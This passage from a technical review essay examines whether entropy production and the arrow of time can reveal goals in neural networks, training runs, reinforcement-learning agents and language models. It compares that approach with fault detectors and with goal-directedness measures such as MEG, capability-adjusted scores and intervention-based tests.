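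Sagawa illustrates this with the rule h′ = 2h + 3y, where h is the old state and y is the new input. If the state starts at 0 and the inputs are 1 and then 2, the state goes from 0 to 3 to 12. To reverse this path, the state would first have to go from 12 to 3, which would take an input of −7. If inputs can only be 1 or 2, this step has probability zero, so the log-ratio is infinite. Feeding in the same inputs in reverse order doesn't reverse the path either, because the state then goes from 0 to 6 to 15.

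The joint entropy production of hidden states and inputs can therefore diverge even when the irreversibility of the inputs alone is finite. This is one reason Sagawa's measure uses only the text. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a further problem because the hidden state grows with each new token if it includes everything the model stores about earlier tokens. A reversed record would show the hidden state shrinking, which the update rule never produces.

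An infinite value is no evidence of a goal, because a network that processes pure noise can produce one too. Take a memory that fades, h′ = h/2 + y, and let a fair coin set each input to +1 or −1. The coin flips have no arrow of time, and the state spreads evenly between −2 and 2. The irreversibility of the hidden states is still infinite. An analyst can make it finite by adding noise to each update or by coarse-graining the record, with these results:

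| Treatment | Irreversibility of the record (nats per step) |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.01 | About 1,700 |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.1 | About 17 |
| Record only which quarter of the range the state is in | Infinite |
| Record only whether the state is positive | 0 |

Adding noise to a network makes every step possible in both directions, but the measured irreversibility then depends mainly on how much noise the analyst chose. Reducing the noise tenfold raises the value 100-fold. At the same noise level, a network whose activity was twice as large would score about four times as high without doing anything different. Adding noise also changes the network, which may no longer perform its task.

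Coarse-graining changes what the estimate describes without changing the network. The sign of the state gives only the latest coin flip, so the sequence of signs is reversible. Knowing which quarter of its range the state is in also reveals the previous flip. The state can move from the second-highest quarter to the highest but never directly back, so the estimate is infinite again.

*An Arrow of Time in Stable Autonomous Generation* (2026) examines whether a second system could generate the same trajectories in reverse and remain stable, instead of comparing probabilities. Under the fading-memory rule, a small error halves at every step, but it doubles when the trajectory is reversed. The paper shows that a correction cannot always restore the lost stability. This kind of irreversibility is closer to active maintenance, because a system that removes errors resists disturbance, although passive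 systems such as a marble settling in a bowl also remove errors.

### Successive layers

*Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) describes how each layer of a transformer adds the outputs of attention and a feed-forward block to a token's current state. A reversed trajectory would run from the final state, which the model uses to predict the next token, back to the representation of the input token.

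These updates are also deterministic once the text is fixed, so the log-ratio has the same problem. The process has no steady state, because the layers have different weights and it stops after a fixed number of steps. In this respect it resembles the spreading ink more than the three-state ring. An analyst could collect states from many prompts and train a classifier to tell forward order from reverse order. The classifier would probably succeed whenever early and late layers differed in any consistent way, even in a network with random weights.

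*Layer by Layer* (2025) measures the entropy of a network's representations at successive layers and finds that it dips in the middle of the network. This entropy describes how varied the representations are, and it is different from entropy production. The dip would also appear if the layers were read in reverse order, so it need not show any direction.

### Symmetric and asymmetric connections

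The divergence disappears if the network's units behave randomly. Aguilera, De Martino and colleagues (2025) analyse such a network in *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*. It is an associative memory, which stores patterns and can restore them from damaged copies. Each of its neurons flips on or off with a probability that depends on its inputs, so every flip can be reversed.

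Let m be a list of how closely the network's activity matches each stored pattern, and let A be a table of how strongly each pattern encourages the others. At steady state, their formula for the entropy production rate becomes:

Σ = N × β × average of (A m) · (dm/dt)

N is the number of neurons, and β measures how reliably they follow their inputs. If A is symmetric, so that any two patterns promote each other equally, the product is the rate of change of a single quantity. That rate averages to zero over a long record, so the entropy production is zero. If A is asymmetric, the product can add up to a nonzero total each time the network goes around a loop of patterns. In one simulation, 1,000 neurons with asymmetric couplings cycled through eight stored patterns. A different set of asymmetric couplings, with four patterns, produced chaos.

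The symmetric network is arguably more goal-like than the cycling one. It reaches the same pattern from many damaged copies and returns to it after a disturbance, so it has both plasticity and persistence. But its irreversibility is zero because it is passively stable, like a marble in a bowl. The cycling network has positive irreversibility but no end state to reach. Asymmetry lets a network produce a sequence, which may or may not serve a goal.

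Irreversibility doesn't require training or a task either. *Entropy Production Rate in Stochastically Time-evolving Asymmetric Networks* (Pham and Gupta, 2026) studies networks whose connections vary at random. Entropy production rose with the variance of the connection strengths and with the speed at which the connections changed. As in the randomly connected Ising model of the brain, the irreversibility came from the wiring alone.

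An analyst cannot always read irreversibility from a network's weights. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) trained networks of 64 neurons to reproduce a noisy oscillator, whose entropy production rate grows with the square of its frequency. They trained 100 networks at each of a range of frequencies and measured the asymmetry of the weights in three ways, but found no clear relationship between asymmetry and entropy production. One reason they suggest is that the networks also encode the currents in their bias terms, which are constants added to the neurons' inputs.

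### A model that learns its data's arrow of time

The closest measurement on a trained AI model concerns a world model, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. In *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models*, Kim (2026) trained a small attention-based model on the movements of a point in a plane. A force of strength a pulls the point towards the centre, while a sideways force of strength ω keeps it circulating. The statistical irreversibility of this motion is 2ω²/a nats per unit time.

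Kim began with symmetric attention, so the model's initial predictions had no circulation. Asymmetry and irreversibility rose together within the first hundred steps of training on circulating data. Across the values of ω Kim tried, the trained model generated trajectories whose irreversibility matched that of the data.

Kim then forced the learned attention to be symmetric. Irreversibility fell from 5.0 to 0.3 nats per unit time, close to the noise floor of about 0.2 that Kim found in a related test. The altered model could no longer predict the circulation far ahead, but it predicted data that only relaxed towards the centre as well as before.

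This is good evidence that the asymmetry causes the irreversibility in this model, and that the model needs it to predict circulating data. It doesn't conflict with the oscillator result, because Kim deliberately gave the model no other way to represent circulation. A large language model has many other components that could contribute, and Kim leaves open how much attention matters there. Long memory is another obstacle. Kim (2026) shows in *Path-Measure Dynamics of Attention-Driven World Models* that a description based only on the present state holds when the model's memory is short compared with the time over which its state changes, but leaves measurements in trained models to future work.

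The world model's only goal is accurate prediction, and it acquired its arrow of time from a particle that regulates nothing. In Kim's theory, a goal enters separately, as the fixed endpoint of a planned path. Asymmetric attention makes planned paths curve, but a model with symmetric attention can also plan. Kim tested prediction but not planning.

Brains can inherit irreversibility in a similar way. *Irreversible behavior drives neural flows in the hippocampus* (Shi and Lynn, 2026) analysed recordings from the hippocampus, where neural activity represents location, as a mouse moved along a virtual track. A model with three parameters, the mouse's average velocity, the variance of that velocity and the resolution with which the neurons encode position, explained the irreversibility of the neural activity. If an AI agent moved along the same track, its hidden states would probably be irreversible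 for the same reason, whether it was heading for a reward or being carried by a conveyor belt.

### Near misses in trained agents

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the irreversibility of a trained agent's activations. A few come close:

- *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) fits a Markov model to the hidden states of reinforcement-learning agents. In agents with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, the hidden states switched less often, and in the part of the network that chooses actions the switches were also more predictable. Neither measure compares the two directions of time.
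- *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) calculates an information measure for 30 trained agents. It averaged 1.42 for a recurrent part of the network and 0.011 for a part without memory. Shuffling the recurrent states in time showed that the measure depends on their order, but a reversible process also has an order that shuffling destroys.
- *Learning Beyond Optimization* (2026) proposes the log-ratio of forward and backward path probabilities as an index of an autonomous system's "flexibility". It interprets a low value as an ability to backtrack and a high value as a tendency to get stuck. On this interpretation, high irreversibility would be a sign of poor thinking, not of purpose.

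Tools exist to measure irreversibility directly. *Identifying nonequilibrium degrees of freedom in high-dimensional stochastic systems* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish forward from reversed trajectories and uses it to find the few variables that carry most of the irreversibility. But with deterministic hidden states, a good enough classifier would almost never be wrong, and its estimate of irreversibility would keep rising with more data or a larger network. An experimenter would need to choose the noise or the coarse-graining in advance, then compare agents with and without a goal while matching their movements and inputs. Otherwise, the result could reflect only the agent's route, as in the mouse.

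### Successive training steps

During training, the trajectory is the series of weights the network passes through. Its reverse would start with the trained network and end with the random initial weights. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, picks a small random batch of examples at each step and changes the weights to reduce the error on that batch. Each step subtracts ηU from the weights, where U is the gradient of the error and η is the step size.

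Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, compare four ways of defining the irreversibility of this process:

- Discretization error is the difference between the actual steps and the smooth path that infinitely small steps would follow.
- Time renormalization measures how much the update rule has to change when two half-size steps replace each full step, over and over.
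- Time-reversal asymmetry measures how far the weights end up from their starting point after one step forward and one step back.
- Entropy production compares the probabilities of the forward and reversed trajectories.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and an error of w²/2, so U equals w. With a step size of 0.1, a step forward from 1 reaches 0.9. A step back uses the gradient at 0.9 and reaches 0.99, which misses the starting point by 0.01. With a step size of 0.01, the step back misses by only 0.0001.

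Entropy production must be modified before it can be included in the comparison. A finite dataset allows only a finite number of updates from any set of weights, and usually none of them leads back to the previous weights, so the log-ratio diverges, as it does for hidden states. Ziyin and colleagues add hypothetical noise of variance σ² to the weights, multiply the entropy production by σ², and let the noise shrink to zero. The product approaches 2η²|U|², or 0.02 in the example. This limit does not depend on the amount of noise, but it is not in nats and measures only the size of the update.

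They prove that, to leading order in the step size, all four definitions lead to the same potential:

φ = (η/4) × |U|²

The proof assumes an update rule that behaves like the gradient of some quantity. In numerical tests, the four measures agreed at small step sizes but differed at larger ones.

Training with finite steps behaves approximately as if it were minimizing the error plus φ. It therefore favours trajectories with small updates, which also have low entropy production. Ziyin and colleagues tested a consequence of this on a two-layer transformer that learned to reverse sequences of 16 tokens. After up to 1,000 training steps, they made the step size five times larger or smaller. The larger step size reduced fluctuations in the updates, as the theory predicts, whereas in a simple linear model it increased them.

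Training can also remain irreversible after the error stops falling. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews work showing that the weights can keep circulating among solutions of similar quality. As in the Brownian gyrator, the cause is uneven noise. Random batches disturb some combinations of weights more than others.

If the noise were ten times as strong in one of two coupled weights as in the other, the irreversibility could be about 1 nat per 1/η steps, the same as for the gyrator. Huang and Deng note that most rigorous results of this kind treat training as a continuous process, an approximation that works best for small steps.

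These results describe the optimizer, not the aims of the model it trains. Suppose one agent is rewarded for pressing a left button and another for pressing a right button. Both start with the same weights, except that the output units for the two buttons are swapped in the second agent. If they receive the same observations and their random choices are mirrored, so that one presses left whenever the other presses right, every update is the same size in both. Their training is therefore equally irreversible, even though it gives them opposite objectives.

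A bias toward small updates could still influence which of several solutions a network reaches, and so perhaps which objective it learns. The experiments by Ziyin and colleagues measure the size of updates but don't test for this influence. Training irreversibility also ends when the developers freeze the weights, but a model with frozen weights can keep pursuing an objective for as long as it runs.

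## Does irreversibility reveal anything about reinforcement-learning agents?

A reinforcement-learning agent is a good test case because its objective is known. Its designers choose the reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. If statistical irreversibility tracked goals, a well-trained policy should differ in irreversibility from a random one, but even a very simple agent shows why it need not.

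### A corridor with a goal at one end

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells and is rewarded for being in cell 5. At each step it moves towards cell 5 with probability 0.9 and away with probability 0.1. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. The figures for this corridor come from a calculation, not an experiment.

At steady state, each cell is nine times as likely as the one before it, so the agent spends 89% of its time in cell 5, 10% in cell 4 and about 1% in the other three. In 1,000 steps, it moves from cell 4 to cell 5 about 89 times (1,000 × 0.099 × 0.9) and back about 89 times (1,000 × 0.889 × 0.1). The other pairs of neighbours balance in the same way, so detailed balance holds exactly and the irreversibility is zero.

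A random walker, which moves either way with probability 0.5, also scores zero, although it spends only 20% of its time in cell 5. The agent scores zero because a corridor, like the three-state ring with one link removed, has no loop. The agent's record is complete, unlike that of the feedback loop, which scored zero when the observer failed to record the inhibitor.

Loops in the environment do not necessarily change this. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, considers navigation problems in which the agent chooses its next state from the neighbours of its present one. The standard Metropolis–Hastings method gives the agent a policy that satisfies detailed balance on any such map, with or without loops. When every state has the same number of neighbours, the agent picks a neighbour at random and always moves there if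 it is at least as desirable as the present state. If it is only a third as desirable, the agent moves there a third of the time.

The agent then spends time in each state in proportion to that state's desirability. Ollivier suggests making desirability grow exponentially with the reward the agent expects from a state. If it grows faster, the agent spends more of its time in the best states, but irreversibility stays at zero at every growth rate.

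Ollivier studies reversible policies because a common learning algorithm that can otherwise fail badly is well behaved under them. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves a related guarantee for agents that learn from another policy's data. Reversible policies are a special case, since every move must have some chance of being undone, and training does not generally produce them.

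In Song and colleagues' word task, the language-model agent Gemini 2.5 Flash settled into alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE", the two words its choices favoured most. Like the blowflies' grooming, a record of this alternation is statistically the same forwards and backwards.

### What resets add

Most reinforcement learning takes place in episodes. When the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time, the simulator puts it back at the start. Suppose that whenever the agent is in cell 5, there is a 10% chance per step that the simulator returns it to cell 1. The record contains jumps from 5 to 1 but none from 1 to 5, so the irreversibility is infinite. It is infinite for the random walker too, because the simulator causes the one-way jump.

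Physicists have the same difficulty with systems that return to a fixed point at random times, as *Bounds on the Entropy Production in Stochastic Resetting with Harmonic Traps* (2026) and *Thermodynamic cost of Brownian computers in the stochastic thermodynamics of resetting* (2023) note. One convention, used in *Entropy production in systems with unidirectional transitions* (2019), counts only the links that the system crosses in both directions. According to *Entropy production of resetting processes* (2022), this always underestimates the total, but the standard formula works again if the system resets to a spread of positions instead of a single point.

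The next table shows results for the corridor under each remedy. In the third column, the simulator still returns the agent from cell 5 to cell 1, but the calculation leaves out that jump. In the fourth, the simulator has a 10% chance at every step of moving the agent to a cell chosen at random from all five. The table also includes an agent that is equally determined to reach cell 1 instead of cell 5.

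| Policy | No resets | Return to start, jump left out | Random relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for cell 5 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Heads for cell 1 | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.27 |
| Random walker | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

*(Statistical irreversibility in nats per step.)*

With resets to the start, the irreversibility score depends on where the goal is. An agent that heads for cell 5 keeps triggering the reset and walking back, while one that heads for cell 1 rarely leaves it. The second agent pursues its goal just as strongly but scores far below the random walker.

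Random relocation gives a more sensible result. Both goal-seekers score 0.27 and the random walker scores zero, because the simulator moves the agent to a position chosen evenly at random and only a goal-seeker consistently returns. But a loose cart on a sloping, shaking floor could move with the same probabilities as either goal-seeker, so it would get the same score in every column, much like the bumped ball in a bowl.

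### The agent's arrow and the environment's

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the arrow of time mostly to learn about the environment. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) train a network to give each state a number, h, that increases as much as possible on average along recorded trajectories. States that tend to come later get higher values, so h rises when a robot breaks a vase. An agent penalized for raising h learns to avoid irreversible damage.

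The learned function h depends on the policy that produces the recordings. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of this person at work, broken vases come before intact ones, so h would rise as vases were mended. To keep such skills from affecting h, they record an agent that acts at random. They add that learning h from an expert's trajectories amounts to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

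This suggests looking for goals by comparing the h learned from an agent with the h learned from random actions in the same environment. The comparison would work only before the agent reaches a steady state, because the average change in any such number is then zero, even for the three-state ring with its constant current. A ball rolling downhill would also produce, over a single descent, an h that rises towards the place where it stops.

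A simpler score, which *Learning to Undo* (2025) attributes to Grinsztajn, uses only the order of states. It is the share of cases in which one state comes after another, rather than before it, in trajectories from a fixed policy. A value near 1 indicates a change that the agent cannot undo, and 0.5 indicates no consistent order. If every episode in the corridor ended when the agent reached cell 5, that cell would always come last, so its score relative to every other cell would be 1 for both the goal-seeker and the random walker.

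Aimless behaviour can also be strongly irreversible. *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) relies on the fact that a finished scene is often easier to take apart than to put together. The agent starts from the goal state, disturbs the scene at random and learns from the recording played backwards, in which the disorder turns into the finished scene. The reversed recording looks purposeful, although the original actions had no goal. Strong irreversibility could therefore mean that an agent is assembling something or that it is aimlessly taking something apart.

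In some environments, the random agent's behavior has no arrow of time, which makes the comparison cleaner. *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (Barkley, Zhang and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) defines a class of environments in which every transition has an equally probable reverse under a corresponding action, once velocities change sign. A spacecraft far from any surface is an example. Firing its engine can slow a descent, and played in reverse, the same thrust speeds up an ascent.

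Time-reversal symmetry can be used to give an agent a second, reversed copy of each experience. When an agent learned to swing up a frictionless pole from camera images, the reversed copies halved the number of environment steps it needed. With weak motors, the extra data led to worse final policies, and friction or hard impacts can make the reversed copies physically impossible. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to pairs of robot tasks that are each other's reverse.

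Under Barkley and colleagues' definition, an agent that chose its actions uniformly at random in such an environment would have zero irreversibility, provided there were a finite number of states and no resets. Any irreversibility would then come from the policy, though not necessarily from a goal, since an agent that always pressed "right" on a ring would be as irreversible as possible.

### A detector based on forward and backward predictions

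*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports the largest experiment on time reversal and trained agents. Its detector, ACTI, is designed to detect faults, in which an agent's sensors, motors or surroundings no longer behave as they did in training. ACTI learns what is normal from recordings of the agent operating without faults.

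ACTI contains two small neural networks. One predicts the next state from the present state and the action. The other is given the next state and the same action, and works out the state before. For each step, ACTI calculates:

contrast = ln P(next state, given present state and action) − ln P(present state, given next state and action)

It then measures how far the contrast is above or below its usual value at that point in an episode, averages this distance over the last 20 steps, and raises an alarm if the average is high.

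ACTI's second network is trained to infer the past, so despite the name, the contrast does not measure the statistical irreversibility of the record. That would require the probability of the reversed step under the ordinary forward dynamics. In the three-state ring, for example, each forward jump has probability 2/3, and an observer who sees the state after the jump can also infer the state before it with probability 2/3. The contrast is zero for every jump, although the ring's irreversibility is 1/3 bit per jump. Mittag and colleagues do not claim to estimate either statistical irreversibility or physical entropy production.

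They tested ACTI in six simulated environments: landing a spacecraft, swinging up a two-part pendulum, controlling three simulated walking or running robots, and playing a small version of the video game Breakout. In each, they trained ten policies independently and treated each policy, not each episode, as one observation. The main comparison covered four kinds of fault:

- random noise in the sensor readings
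- readings that drop to zero
- a sudden shift in all the readings
- an actuator that sticks, so that the agent's commands have no effect or only a partial one

Before running any detector, they set each fault's severity by how much it changed the recordings, so they could not choose severities that favoured ACTI.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a step with a fault gets a higher score than a step without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. ACTI scored 0.958, the highest of fifteen detectors. The best detector from earlier work, an ensemble of networks that predict the next state, scored 0.917. The difference was largest for the mildest faults, at 0.923 against 0.827. ACTI was also more than 100 times faster.

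### The forward-only control

To check whether time reversal helps to monitor agents, Mittag and colleagues also tested a version of ACTI with only the forward network but the same capacity, training, calibration and smoothing. If ACTI succeeded because it compared the two directions, removing the backward network should have made the detector worse.

ACTI did not outperform its forward-only version, which scored 0.002 higher, a difference well within chance (p = 0.42). The forward-only version was significantly better, by 0.004, on a related measure of how many alarms are genuine, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. A backward-only version was also indistinguishable from ACTI. The researchers note that this does not prove the versions are equivalent, but they recommend the forward-only one.

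The gains came from other parts of the design. For faults of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the score by 0.040, and adjusting for the usual value at each point in the episode raised it by 0.009. Giving the networks the agent's actions as input raised the score by 0.010 across all severities.

Mittag and colleagues intended the contrast to cancel out steps that are hard to predict in either direction, but they suggest that the adjustment for normal values may already do this. The two networks also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be similar.

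Bayes' rule suggests another reason. If both networks were perfect, the contrast would depend only on how common the two states are when the agent takes that action, so the backward network would add information about which states the agent usually visits. Adding a separate score for unusual combinations of state and action did not improve detection either.

The direction of the contrast was also uninformative in Breakout, the one environment where it was examined, because faults made the contrast unusual but not consistently higher or lower. The contrast alone scored 0.49 and its negative 0.55, both close to guessing, while distance from the normal value in either direction scored 0.92.

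### Comparing scores at the same moment

Comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault can also make the detector look better than it is, because scores often rise during a normal episode too, for example when the spacecraft's movements become harder to predict as it touches down. If a fault begins a third of the way through an episode, a detector that only counted steps would pass this test perfectly.

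Matched-time evaluation removes the problem by pairing each faulty episode with a fault-free one started from the same random seed, then comparing their scores at the same step, such as step 300. Any rise that happens in every episode affects both scores.

Correcting for the time of the step can change a detector's score a lot. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on the landing task with nine kinds of fault. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.90 when they compared steps before and after the fault, but only 0.54 when they compared steps at matched times. They also ran it on episodes with no fault and labelled the later steps as faulty. It scored 0.81, so most of its apparent success came from the time of the step. This detector does not measure irreversibility, but an irreversibility score could also change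 with the time of the step.

In the later study, ACTI was one of the eight detectors, out of fifteen, that reported these nonexistent faults. In an early trial with one policy and no matching, knowing the agent's actions seemed to improve the score by 0.09. With matched times and ten policies per environment, the improvement was 0.01.

### From faults to goals

Mittag and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish normal from faulty conditions in agents that had all been trained to earn a reward. This does not show whether irreversibility reveals a goal. A random agent also has a normal pattern that a fault would disturb, so an alarm indicates only that something has changed.

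No published study seems to have compared the irreversibility of trained, random and differently rewarded policies in the same environment. Judging by the corridor, that environment should have no one-way resets, and preferably be one in which a random policy scores zero. Experimenters would also need the controls from the fault study. They would have to train many policies for each reward, because a difference between two agents could be an accident of training. They would also have to compare policies at matching stages of an episode, because a trained lander may have touched down while a random one is still tumbling.

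The most demanding control would be to compare irreversibility with a simpler measure computed from the same recordings. In the corridor without resets, the agent that heads for cell 5 spends 89% of its time in that cell, the random walker spends 20% and the agent that heads for cell 1 spends about 0.01%. Counting visits to cell 5 therefore distinguishes all three policies, but irreversibility does not, because it is zero for each of them.

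## How do tests based on goals and interventions compare?

An observer would count visits to cell 5 only after guessing that cell 5 matters. Other tests for goal-directedness also need something that a passive recording lacks, such as a candidate goal, a causal model or the ability to change the system's surroundings. But their results are evidence about goals, not only about the direction of time.

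### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict that behavior by assuming the system pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

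The analyst writes the candidate goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The next step is to work out how something with that goal would behave, without assuming that it is any good at pursuing it. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. MEG uses whichever of these policies best predicts the observed choices:

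MEG = average of the sum over decisions of [ln P(choice, for the best-fitting goal-seeker) − ln(1 / number of options)]

In their running example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting goal-seeker does the same, and a random chooser would do so half the time:

MEG = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats

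A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score zero.

Like statistical irreversibility, MEG is an average log-ratio of probabilities, but it compares a goal-seeker's choices with random ones. The corridor agent has zero irreversibility when there are no resets, but its MEG over a long run is about 0.36 nats per decision with cell 5 as the candidate goal. The random walker has zero irreversibility and zero MEG.

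MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. They made the best policy worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones. They then calculated MEG for the true reward, and also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour.

| Share of random moves | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG with the goal unknown (nats) |
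|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. The gap between the columns is surprising, because these policies were pursuing the true reward. One possible reason is that they made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas an agent trying to avoid the cliff would make fewer mistakes near it. If so, a policy can score low even when the analyst has identified its goal correctly, because the analyst's model of its mistakes is wrong.

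In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to several. For an optimal policy, MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 16.8 with three, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When the goal was unknown, MEG stayed between 32 and 36 nats, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a goal narrower than the true one predicted its route well.

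The system's choices can come from a recording, but working out what a goal-seeker would do requires running other policies in the same environment. The score also depends on which outcomes the analyst considers. If the goal may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. If the system pursues an outcome the analyst left out, the score may be close to zero.

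MEG also doesn't exclude passive systems. The loose cart that moves like the corridor agent would score the same 0.36 nats if the analyst treated its movements as choices. A system that reliably avoids an outcome scores as highly as one that reliably reaches it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign to the measure would distinguish them.

### Ability, effort and belief in language models

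An agent can do badly at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error of about 10%. A separate task, in which the model only has to estimate one block's height, shows how accurately it can measure. From those errors, the researchers simulate the tower it would build if it measured as carefully every time. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's own 16.5.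 Its goal-directedness would be 1.5/2, or 0.75. (These heights are invented.)

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, all since superseded. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

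The score depends on how well the small tasks reveal a model's abilities, and it measures pursuit of only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to finish promptly could cut its measurements short, so a low score could come from a competing goal.

An agent may also pursue a goal with mistaken beliefs about where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw a maze as text and moved towards a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. After a swap, the ideal route can be the old one in reverse, so we can tell that both routes are correct only if we know where the goal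 is.

Objects that only looked like goals did affect the model. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data.

To find out how the model represented the maze's layout, researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal in the reconstructed maze. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from poor information about the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

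This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only four possible moves, some moves that are wrong in the real maze would be right in an inaccurate reconstruction by chance. The real maze also accounted for about 87% of the moves, more than the reconstruction did. The reconstruction accounted for more moves than the real maze when several possible positions were allowed for the agent and the goal, but this also gave each move more ways to count as correct. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in single layers at the positions they had decoded, the model's behaviour did not change, so they have not shown that the model uses the map they found.

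### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is also a mouse looking for cheese, this time on ice. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. An experimenter tests the mouse as follows:

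1. Let the mouse learn until its behaviour settles. It should choose right.
2. Put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse learn again. If it now chooses left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
3. Make its choice irrelevant, for example by sending it left or right at random whatever it chooses. An agent's policy should then stop responding to the position of the cheese.
4. Restore the effect of its choice, but make getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

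The third step excludes the ball in a bowl. Tilting the bowl changes which way the ball rolls, but it would do so even if nothing further depended on the ball's position.

The method also separates the corridor agent from the cart, provided the experimenter includes the agent's training in the test. If the designers moved the reward to cell 1 and retrained the agent, it would head for cell 1, whereas the cart would roll downhill wherever the reward was. Without retraining, the agent would keep heading for cell 5, so Kenton and colleagues do not count a policy with fixed weights as an agent. They treat a thermostat the same way. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

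The results can reveal influences that are easy to overlook. Suppose a recommendation system maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its users built from past data. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the data would change, and so would the recommendations. By this test, the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its objective doesn't include them.

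Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every agent correctly, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, the system must adapt optimally to each change, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they choose. When these conditions fail, the procedure may find agents that aren't there.

It also requires distinguishing ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from the "mechanisms" behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that one can describe the same mouse with or without separate mechanisms, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the first description. A reader's comment on a forum summary of *Discovering Agents* adds that people can change their whole policy after a single event, which makes the distinction even less clear. Language-model agents can also change their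 behavior when they read about a change in their instructions, so testing them might not require retraining.

### Scrambling what a system knows

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, presents the theory that most closely links thermodynamics and goals. It centers on semantic information, the part of a system's information about its surroundings that the system needs in order to persist. To measure it, an experimenter disrupts the correlations between systems and their surroundings and checks how much worse the systems persist.

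Three of their examples show how this works. Moving rocks from one field to another hardly affects how many are still rocks a year later. Moving hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean under cool air hardly affects their survival over the next hour. But if birds that have hidden food for the winter are moved to unfamiliar forests, they can't find the food, and more of them die. Rocks and hurricanes therefore have little semantic information and the birds have a lot, whereas a test based on irreversibility would group the hurricanes with the birds.

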